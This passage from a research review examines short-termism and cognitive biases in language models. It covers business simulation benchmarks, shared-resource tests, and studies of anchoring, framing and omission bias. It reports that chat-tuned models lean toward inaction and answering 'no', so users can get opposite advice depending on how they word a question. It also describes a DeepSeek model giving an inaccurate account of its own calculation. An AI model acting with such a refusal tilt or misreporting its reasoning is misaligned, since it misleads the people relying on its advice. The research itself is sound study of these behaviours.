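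*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents in a simulation where they run a software startup for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. Spending reduces the balance at once, but its effects on revenue and reputation come weeks later. The researchers ran 16 models three times each. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than $1 million, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so only once, going bankrupt in its other two runs. A simple program with fixed prices and no language model earned $15.8 million, compared with $12.6 million for Fable 5's best run. However, the program had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the same simulation.

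Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending to protect its cash, yet ended its best run with only about $71,000. Claude Opus 4.8 won many customers early, became passive once it had built up cash, and had lost them all by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and ended with five times as much money.

The score counted only the final balance, so the agents gained nothing from having money sooner, although Opus 4.8's choice to live off early gains looks like short-termism. Poor foresight better explains much of the difference between models. An agent that can't predict next month's balance can't judge whether an investment will pay off, however much it values the future. Each week the agents had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and early in the simulation Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt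 in every run.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested finished with more than the $1 million it started with. An agent that spent almost nothing would probably have kept most of that money, so the losses came from spending that was not earned back within the 50 days. This suggests bad judgement about consequences more than neglect of the future.

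*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. Fifteen models made a profit on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money 14-fold. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, usually because the agent had bought stock it never sold. In one of them, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops with goods in January, could not sell enough and went bankrupt in May.

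These agents spent too much on future sales, whereas impatience would have led them to spend too little. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before receiving any revenue. The platform held each payment for nine days, and the agent then had to withdraw it, so agents needed to plan their purchases around when the money would arrive. Some agents also overlooked money they already had. On 66 of the 177 days when a bank account was overdrawn, the platform wallet held enough to cover the shortfall.

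Holding more cash did not reliably help. Three models never let their bank balance fall below 15,000 yuan, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners kept the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

Poor memory probably explains some of the other mistakes. Once a conversation exceeded 120,000 tokens, the software deleted the oldest part, but the agent could save up to 20 notes that would not be deleted. Agents used only 2.1% of their actions on these notes. When they bought the same item from the same honest supplier again, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a better price as the year went on. Agents also returned to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from that supplier at least twice.

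Fan and colleagues could not separate the effect of deleted history from that of unused notes or poor reasoning about past deals. The agents also had no clear warning, because no message identified which supplier had made a bad delivery.

Weaker models had the opposite problem in the simulation in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026). They left money idle while the shop's fixed costs mounted every day. The 15 models lost money in 51% of runs, and the best strategy that human experts designed earned more than twice what the best model earned on average. Idle money can't be a sign of impatience here either, since only final wealth counted. The agents apparently failed to find good uses for the money or to see what waiting would cost.

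Keeping to a plan also helps only while the plan is good. Fable 5 did best in CEO-Bench partly by changing its plan late in the run. In E-Commerce Bench, nine of the 18 models changed prices fewer than three times a year even though demand was changing. *RetailBench* (2026) likewise found that agents were far from having stable, high-performing policies for pricing and restocking a shop.

In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), newer models ran businesses in a simulated coffee supply chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most over 90 days, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra, but this ranking doesn't show whether these models plan better than their predecessors.

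### Quick fixes in code

Programmers face a similar choice when they can either patch a fault quickly or reorganise the code around it. Suppose the patch takes 10 minutes and each of five later changes then takes 15 minutes, for a total of 85. Reorganising takes 30 minutes, but each later change then takes 5, for a total of 55. An agent that tries to finish the current task as fast as possible will choose the patch.

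Standard coding tests can't detect this mistake. On SWE-bench, an agent repairs a reported fault in a software project, and the project's own tests determine whether it succeeded. Fan and colleagues note that such tasks end as soon as the agent meets the goal, so a patch that will cause trouble later earns the same score as a careful repair. If developers also train models on these scores, the training doesn't favour the careful repair.

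A better test would measure the total effort each agent spends on a series of changes to the same code. Telling half of the agents about the later changes in advance would help identify the cause of any short-sighted choices. If only the agents that were told reorganised the code, the others had failed to anticipate the later work. If the agents that were told still chose the patch, they might be impatient or bad at reorganising code.

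### Using up what others share

Overuse of a shared resource can also destroy later income. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five boats that take a total of 50 tonnes a month can continue indefinitely, catching 600 tonnes a year. If they instead take 80% of the fish every month, they catch 80 tonnes in the first month, 32 in the second and about 13 in the third, and only about 133 over the year.

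When several boats fish the same lake, each gains from its own extra catch while the others bear most of the loss. Even a patient captain who foresees the outcome may fish heavily if she expects the others to empty the lake. Overuse by a group is therefore weak evidence that any one member is short-sighted. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents could use a shared resource sustainably. To interpret such a test, researchers need to know how patient each agent is and what it expects the others to do.

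Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied resources that don't grow back. In one of their four settings, four to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs, and they all shared an overnight budget too small to run every job. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12% in teams and 32% as a single agent.

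In the largest teams, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents did anything, so the teams' main problem was not a rush to use up the budget. Low scores were especially associated with spending on jobs that never finished, which suggests that agents started work without checking whether the shared budget would last.

A related setting shows more clearly what was missing. Four agents each had to get a software repair accepted before a release deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all four repairs. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while a single agent achieved 92% and 93% respectively. The teams often dealt with less valuable repairs first. Both models' teams reached 97% after the researchers gave them a leader, told every agent the order of priority and had the leader drop the last repair at the start.

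The agents' failure was closer to short-sighted search than to impatience or poor memory. None of them had worked out how one agent's use of the resource would affect the others, but they could carry out a good plan for the group once they had one.

Groups of agents can also use too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents choosing between two services, A and B, after a report that A had no capacity. A later began working again. In one test, nine agents could see from a shared record that A had just completed a job. Agents returned to A, but sometimes all nine did, leaving B idle. They had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so they tended to choose the same service. If they had known the services' capacities, they could have completed about 7.3 jobs on average by each choosing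 A with a probability of 0.81. Leaving a working service idle immediately reduces the group's output, so a preference for the present cannot explain it.

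## Anchoring, framing and loss aversion, and whether scale or reasoning removes them

Researchers have studied anchoring, framing and loss aversion in language models much more than short-termism. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, many people refuse a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. If larger models and longer reasoning removed these biases, they might remove short-termism too.

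Early results suggested that more advanced models might lose these biases. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 classic puzzles from psychology and found several human-like errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Later studies with more models and more biases have found no such simple trend.

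### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues' benchmark covers the most biases. They started from a list of 188, ranked them by how often research on management decisions mentions them, and kept 30 near the top that they could test in a language model. GPT-4o filled in the details of 200 business decisions, such as whether a drug company should move on to the next phase of its trials. They tested each bias on five variants of each decision, for a total of 1,000 tests per bias.

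Information bias, the wish for more information even when it cannot affect the decision, had the highest average score, at 0.54. A doctor shows it by ordering a test whose result would not change the treatment. Framing averaged 0.41, anchoring 0.39 and loss aversion 0.33. Hyperbolic discounting came lower, at 0.24. (These published averages seem to include the random baseline, so the true figures are about 5% higher.)

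None of the 20 models had a clearly negative score for hyperbolic discounting, so a shift in the human direction was common in models from 2024, though usually modest. On a seven-point scale with a reference value of zero, an answer that moves one step, from 3 to 4, scores 0.25. Scores ranged from near zero in Llama 3.2 1B, WizardLM-2 8x22B and GPT-4o mini to 0.80 in Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. The alternative explanations for such shifts still apply, including a fixed penalty for any delay and doubts about the payer.

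The models strongly reversed two human biases, leaning towards change more than people do in both cases. One was status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, such as staying with an expensive insurer out of habit. The other was the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. Their results for individual biases help explain why. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six families.

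| Smaller → larger model | Hyperbolic discounting | Anchoring | Framing | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 0.03 → 0.22 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash → Pro | 0.29 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.11 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.46 | 0.29 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 27B | 0.35 → 0.18 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.52 |
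| Mistral Small → Large | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| WizardLM-2 7B → 8x22B | 0.26 → 0.02 | −0.05 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.49 | 0.44 → 0.73 |

Anchoring was stronger in the larger model in five of the six pairs, while framing was weaker in four. Hyperbolic discounting was weaker in the larger model in four pairs, though only slightly in Mistral, and much stronger in Llama and GPT-4o. A single number for each model doesn't show these changes separately.

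Another flaw in the overall measure is that it averages the size of every score and ignores the sign. The 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41, while the random baseline scored 0.54. The measure therefore ranks random choice, which has no bias, as more biased than any of the models, and some of each model's total must come from erratic answers. Llama 3.2 1B tied for the lowest total even though it failed to pick any option in a third of its tests.

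### Knowledge grows with size, but human tastes can remain

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) did find that larger models were less biased. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, then varied the details. They gave 45 models five versions of the scenarios, from a bare question to one with a lot of context, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5.

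The Qwen2.5 models give the clearest comparison by size because they differ in little else. In the table, availability bias means judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, such as choosing to drive after hearing about a frightening flight. Representativeness bias means judging by resemblance to a stereotype, such as assuming that a man with tattoos is the photographer.

| Share of biased answers | 0.5B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
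|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 36% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Representativeness | 57% | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| All eight biases | 57% | 39% | 31% | 31% |

Model size reduced anchoring most on questions that a model could answer from knowledge. In one of the study's examples, a user mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asks how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored. A model that knows Florida has more than 20 million residents can ignore the 130,000, but a manager choosing an advertising budget in the Malberg benchmark has no such fact to rely on. This may be why anchoring fell with model size in this study but usually rose with it in the Malberg benchmark.

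The lack of progress on representativeness may not be a failure. One example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in a shirt and smart trousers, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count "the one in the shirt" as biased, but clothes are evidence about someone's job.

Knipper and colleagues also scored the models without a neutral prompt for comparison. A model that guessed among three options would give the "biased" answer about a third of the time, so part of the improvement over the smallest models could be due to less guessing. Averaged over the eight biases, Qwen2.5 did not improve between 32 and 72 billion parameters, and their other models levelled off similarly.

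In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models separate questions about preferences and beliefs. They tested an advanced large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to gambles, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how much to infer from a small sample. Each model answered every question 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human mistake) or other.

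One of the preference questions comes from a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Suppose you have just received $1,000. You can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. Now suppose you have received $2,000 and must accept either giving back $500 for certain or an even chance of giving back $1,000 or nothing. Most people gamble. Yet both questions offer the same choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000.

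The four advanced large models gave these results:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models tended to give more human-like answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Of the ten belief questions, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Each prompt contained both versions of a paired question and an instruction to treat them separately, and the large models still reversed their preferences between the two.

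Gemini models were about 23 percentage points less likely than GPT models to answer a preference question rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer a belief question rationally.

Two tasks closer to finance gave the same split. In the first, the models that could read charts forecast a series in which

next value = μ + ρ × last value + random noise

Here ρ (rho) measures how persistent the series is. With μ at zero and ρ at 0.5, a value of 10 should lead to a forecast of 5. People tend to overestimate ρ, and someone who takes it to be 0.8 will forecast 8. The smaller models also overestimated ρ, while the larger ones came close to the true value. In the second task, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models behaved more like people in this task, because their investments depended more on how visually striking the price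 path was.

Bini and colleagues suspect that human ratings during training make models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate, but they tested neither idea. Their evidence on preferences also comes from only six questions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the distinction between preferences and beliefs would explain the mixed results on model size. A model that gets better at finding correct answers should form more accurate beliefs, but this need not reduce a preference for certainty, which has no correct level and is common in the text and ratings that models learn from.

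### Doing nothing and saying no

On moral questions, some models showed a stronger omission bias than people do. Omission bias is a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over equal or lesser harm that comes from acting. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine that carries a tiny risk and accept a larger risk from the disease. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found this by comparing people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

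In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and the four models answered 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes 13 as moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine as conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as saving water in a drought. The models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, and they were more altruistic than people in the other nine.

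Language models' altruism depended heavily on whether it required action. Staying in a job you hate because it helps many people, for example, is altruistic but only requires carrying on as before. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, and about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

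A "no" to "Do you quit?" could reflect either a bias toward inaction or a tendency to answer "no". Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate these explanations. The models were still biased toward inaction, and most were also biased toward answering "no" however the question was worded. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, switching whether "yes" or "no" stood for the same choice shifted responses by 4.6 percentage points for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. A user could therefore get opposite advice depending on whether they ask about staying in a meeting or leaving it.

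Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced both biases to the later stages of training, because the chat version of Llama 3.1 had them and the pretrained version did not. Pretrained models sometimes show little bias because their answers barely depend on the question, so Centaur is a useful check. It is the same pretrained model with further training on data from psychology experiments, and it had neither bias. The tendency to say no apparently came from training the model to be a helpful chatbot rather than from training on human choices.

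### What longer reasoning changes

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. Reasoning models might therefore be expected to show less bias.

The results of Knipper and colleagues support this for framing. DeepSeek made reasoning versions of several Qwen and Llama models by training them further on reasoning text. At 14 billion parameters, the ordinary Qwen2.5 gave the biased answer to 64% of framing questions and the reasoning version to 17%. At 32 billion, the shares were 40% and 14%. For anchoring, the shares hardly changed, from 30% to 31% at 14 billion and from 28% to 27% at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 barely improved, even on framing.

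A model can answer their framing questions correctly by calculation. One asks it to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. A model that subtracts 11 from 100 will find that the first surgeon has an 89% success rate and choose correctly. In the Malberg benchmark, the model sees only one frame per session, so it has no second description to compare.

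*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports large differences in how often two models would sacrifice one person to save several. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Asked 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, the reasoning model o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time and GPT-4o never did.

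Reasoning may have removed omission bias, but "yes" meant acting in both dilemmas, so a weaker habit of saying no could produce the same result. The two models also differ in more than reasoning. Reversing the question, as Cheung, Maier and Lieder did, would separate omission bias from a habit of saying no.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) is the most direct test of whether more thinking reduces bias. Kraishan took 30 vignettes from the Malberg benchmark, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, some of which reasoned before answering. For those, he requested a thinking limit of 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and he also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking switched off. He ran each combination ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

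His score differs slightly from the one in the benchmark. It is the change in the average answer as a share of the whole scale:

s = k × (average with the trigger − average without it) / (number of options − 1)

Again, k is set so that a positive score means a bias in the same direction as in humans. On a budget scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, a score of 0.16 is a shift of 16 percentage points.

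Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 higher in absolute value than their counterparts' (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The counterparts typically scored about 0.25, so the interval is consistent with at most a very small benefit on questions like these. Scores did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer. In Claude and GPT-5.1, longer reasoning moved the signed scores slightly further from the human direction rather than towards zero.

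The amount of thinking varied little between limits, though. Claude averaged 437 tokens under the lowest limit and 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 under all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limits and averaged about 1,300 to 1,600 tokens at every setting. The experiment therefore mostly compares no thinking with a few paragraphs of it, or a page or two with slightly more, and cannot show what happens when a model works on a decision for an hour.

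Kraishan's other finding was that most biases ran backwards.

| Bias | An example in people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A high number in the question raises an estimate | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | "90% survive" appeals more than "10% die" | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Refusing a coin toss with favourable odds | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
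| Confirmation bias | Consulting only people who already agree | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Funding a failing project because of past spending | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Fearing flights after news of a crash | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

All seven models showed anchoring, and all seven tended in the opposite direction from humans on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. But with only five vignettes per bias, only anchoring and the reversed framing effect remained statistically significant after correction for testing six biases at once. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, but results varied so much between vignettes that its interval includes zero.

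These results conflict with those of Malberg and colleagues, who found positive averages for framing and loss aversion using the same pool of tests. Kraishan offers three possible explanations: he tested newer models, collected ten answers per question and used a small sample of vignettes. He doubts that the small sample alone explains the difference, because all seven models showed effects in the same direction. But they all answered the same five vignettes, so something unusual in those could have affected every model similarly. Reading an answer scale backwards would also reverse the results for every model, although Kraishan reports following the benchmark's settings for scale direction.

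Testing an older model on Kraishan's five framing vignettes, with his scoring, could help explain the reversal. GPT-4o scored 0.48 on framing in the original benchmark. If it scored negative on Kraishan's test, the reversal would be due to the vignettes or the method, whereas a positive score would mean that newer models had really changed.

### Warnings, steering and earlier messages

Since thinking for longer did little, researchers have tried telling models to avoid a bias. Bini and colleagues asked models to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk. Answers to both kinds of question became modestly more rational. Adding useful information to the instruction did not effectively correct the biases either.

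More detailed prompts reduced most biases in the Knipper study, particularly when they included a request for objective, accurate or fair answers. The share of answers showing availability bias fell from 28% with the barest prompt to 13% with a detailed one. But overattribution, the tendency to blame behaviour on character instead of circumstances, rose from 33% to 48%, perhaps because the extra detail drew attention to the behaviour. An example of overattribution is rejecting an irritable job candidate who may be having a bad day.

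Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that prompts warning against bias can also make some biases worse. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four groups of biases. Without a warning, the models chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. Warnings improved the score for independence from option order by 40.5%. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, where accuracy meant giving the same answer with the trigger as without it.

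A model can follow the instruction "ignore the order of the options" literally. A warning that past examples may mislead gives less clear guidance, especially if some of the examples are relevant. In response, a model might overcorrect or change an answer that was already sound.

Huang and colleagues also tried steering models' internal activity. They found directions to steer along by comparing prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with prompts that questioned it. A probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with 97.8% accuracy, although it may partly have detected the instruction instead of the bias. Steering along these directions cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%, which is better evidence that they are linked to the bias.

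Steering barely reduced Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers steered against judgement biases. The steering directions in the two models were almost unrelated, so developers would have to find new ones for each model.

For anchoring, Kraishan tried a simpler instruction, asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score on all five vignettes, but by an average of only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect. With so few vignettes, the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

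Most of these experiments ask a single question in a fresh conversation, but people often bring their own biases to longer conversations. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a model picks up those biases. They used nine biases from the Malberg benchmark and asked each question either on its own, after a neutral message from the user, or after a message that expressed one of the nine biases. In an invented example, a manager writes that her team always finishes early and then asks how long a project will take. They paired each user bias with each model bias across 300 scenarios, for a total of 24,300 combinations.

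The biased message raised the average size of the bias score in six of the eight models, but most of the rise came from having any earlier message at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 with a neutral one and 0.401 with a biased one. GPT-4o scored 0.378 both with no earlier message and with a biased one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier message lowered the score from 0.393 to 0.293 if it was neutral and to 0.330 if it was biased.

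In Llama-3.1-8B, a user message that showed the bias being tested had no more effect than one that showed a different bias. The effect depended on which bias the researchers were measuring in the model. The planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) rose in all eight models whatever the user had said, while anchoring and confirmation bias barely changed.

These scores are unsigned, which makes the rise harder to interpret. An extra message that only made a model's answers more erratic would raise the average score even if no bias had grown. Signed averages would show whether the models moved further in the direction of the human bias.

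### Human-like, rational or reversed

Answers that match the human pattern and answers that reverse it can each be rational or irrational, depending on what triggers them and on the standard for a good answer.

A random number should not change a model's answer, and neither should a different description of the same facts. Any consistent shift, in either direction, is an error. The reversed framing effect in Kraishan's results is twice as large as the human-like anchoring effect. An example of a reversed framing effect would be rating a supplier higher when told that 20% of its deliveries are late than when told that 80% are on time. This model would pass a test for human framing errors, even though its choices depend on the wording.

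Loss aversion is different, because it can be rational either to take a gamble or to refuse it. The coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 is worth $5 on average. Someone who can repeat it many times should usually accept, while someone who needs the $100 for rent should not. Kraishan suggests that a chooser who cared only about average payoffs would produce the models' reversed scores. If so, a score of −0.586 could reflect sound decisions for a large company and reckless ones for a household.

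The label "rational" can reflect a preference about risk. In the question about receiving $1,000 or $2,000, Bini and colleagues counted only choosing the certain option in both versions as rational. Someone who gambled both times would be just as consistent but would be classed as "other".

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions whether developers should remove such biases at all. It argues that people's shortcuts often work well in context, and that removing one means choosing what should replace it. For example, a self-driving car might be about to hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Both driving straight on and turning reflect a moral view, so a car without omission bias would still be acting on one.

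This argument is strong for omission bias and for attitudes to risk and delay, where people reasonably disagree, but much weaker for anchoring on a random number, which is never informative. It also does not justify the tendency to answer "no", because a model that contradicts itself when a user rewords the question is not applying any moral view.

The same model can even look biased in one study and unbiased in another that tests the same bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the anchoring question of Bini and colleagues mostly rationally, but scored 0.41 for anchoring in the Malberg benchmark. It also gave mostly human-like answers to at least two of Bini and colleagues' three questions on prospect theory, the theory of risky choice that includes loss aversion, but scored 0.01 for loss aversion in the Malberg benchmark. Neither study measured a general tendency to be biased.

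Averaging across biases hides these differences. The six averages in Kraishan's table have a mean of −0.17, which suggests a model that leans mildly against human biases. But the model shows reliable anchoring in the human direction, and more than half of the −0.17 comes from loss aversion, whose direction is uncertain. Dropping the signs stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it treats human-like, reversed and erratic answers alike. In the Bini study, Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly human-like on five of 16 questions, but that count alone doesn't show that all five concerned preferences.

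Short-termism could be a matter of preference or of calculation. How much a later payment matters to someone is a preference, so if the pattern in the Bini study holds, larger models should give more human-like answers. But working out what the payment is worth takes arithmetic, which larger models should do better. The Malberg benchmark shows no consistent effect of model size on hyperbolic discounting, and the Knipper, Kraishan and Weerasekara studies all left that bias out. A study with Kraishan's design could fill the gap if it used all 1,000 of the Malberg benchmark's hyperbolic discounting tests, reported the signed scores, and included problems that lead models to think for much longer.

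## What a model's answer to a psychology question can show

A person who takes $100 today over $110 next week probably wants the money sooner. A language model that gives the same answer has no use for the money, and it may have recognised the experiment, predicted what most people would say, or picked whichever option came first. A test can therefore find a bias that would not affect the model's actions, or miss one that would.

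### Recognising the experiment

Papers and textbooks usually print a classic psychology question with the common human answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. A model trained on this material could reproduce either the common answer or the correction. Bini and colleagues, for example, took questions from the research literature, so a model that had memorized the original paper could give an answer classed as "human-like" or "rational" without comparing the gambles.

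Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3 had seen the classic questions during training, and found that small changes to the wording altered its answers. Bose (2026) tested for recognition more systematically in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content came from the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

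One task adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the lengths of lines after several other people all give the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted participants answered wrongly before the model replied. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Zero means no effect. Each conformity figure is the share of answers that followed the group. An anchoring score of 1 means the model roughly repeated the anchor.

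| Effect | Textbook content, not named | Textbook content, named | Invented content, not named | Invented content, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In these replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

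Naming the experiment may simply work as an instruction to behave like a participant. The framing result also rules out the simplest kind of recall, in which the model repeats a published figure, because that should produce a larger effect on the textbook question than on an invented one, and the effect was larger on the invented one. The model may instead have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out. Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, to see whether the model follows the name or the task.

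Two of the zeros are weaker evidence of an absence of bias than they seem. Without the name, the model chose the safe option almost every time under both framings, which left little room for a difference between them to show. The sunk-cost questions stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was cheaper, so the model could avoid the bias just by relying on those statements.

The model ignored anchors when it knew the answer and followed them almost completely when the quantity was invented. A test that used only familiar facts would have missed this anchoring. But the anchor was the only information the model had about the invented quantities, so relying on it may have been reasonable.

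The best way to keep a model from relying on memory of a known experiment is to disguise the experiment and generate new content for it. *Machine Psychology* (2023) also recommends testing many wordings of each task. It is hard to say how new the content must be. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may still rely on memory when a known question is changed only slightly, and that familiarity affects people's performance too. A lower score on a new version could also mean that the new version is harder. When Llama 3.3 70B was told which experiment it was in and given a cooperative personality, its conformity fell from 46% when the task used lines to 4% when it used strings of symbols. Bose interprets this as a sign of recall, but Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when no group was present.

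Researchers can also check whether a model has memorised a text. *Centaur* (2024), which introduced the model of that name, did this by measuring how well the model predicted each experiment's description. The method fits a curve to the running total of the log-probabilities the model gives to the words:

total after x tokens = −A × (1 − e^(−Bx))

If a model has memorised a passage, it can predict nearly every word after the first few, so the total soon stops falling and B is large. None of the experiments in Centaur's training collection crossed the threshold for suspicion. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model could still have learned a famous finding and identify the experiment when it is reworded.

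### Answering for a typical person

A model trained to predict human writing may treat "Which would you prefer?" as a question about what a person would reply. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two ways to read the answer, as one representative person's or as a random draw from the population. If 60% of people would take $100 now, a model answering as the representative person would always take it and a model answering as a random person would take it 60% of the time, but neither result would measure the model's own discount rate.

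In an exchange that Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce, a DeepSeek model switched to waiting for 20 cents when the sooner payment fell to 14. Asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences or use for money. It said it had simulated a human response and had estimated a discount rate "commonly observed" in such experiments. Qwen3 also said it had simulated a plausible human pattern. Gemini first attributed its choice to a "personal valuation" but, when questioned, called it an illustration of an economic principle.

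In its explanation, DeepSeek described the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%. Its answer also meant preferring 15 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, which implies a discount rate of more than 14,000% a year, about 40 times the highest median rate in Thaler's study. People do discount tiny sums steeply, so the comparison is rough, but the model probably did not look up a typical rate and apply it. It may still have been imitating people in some other way.

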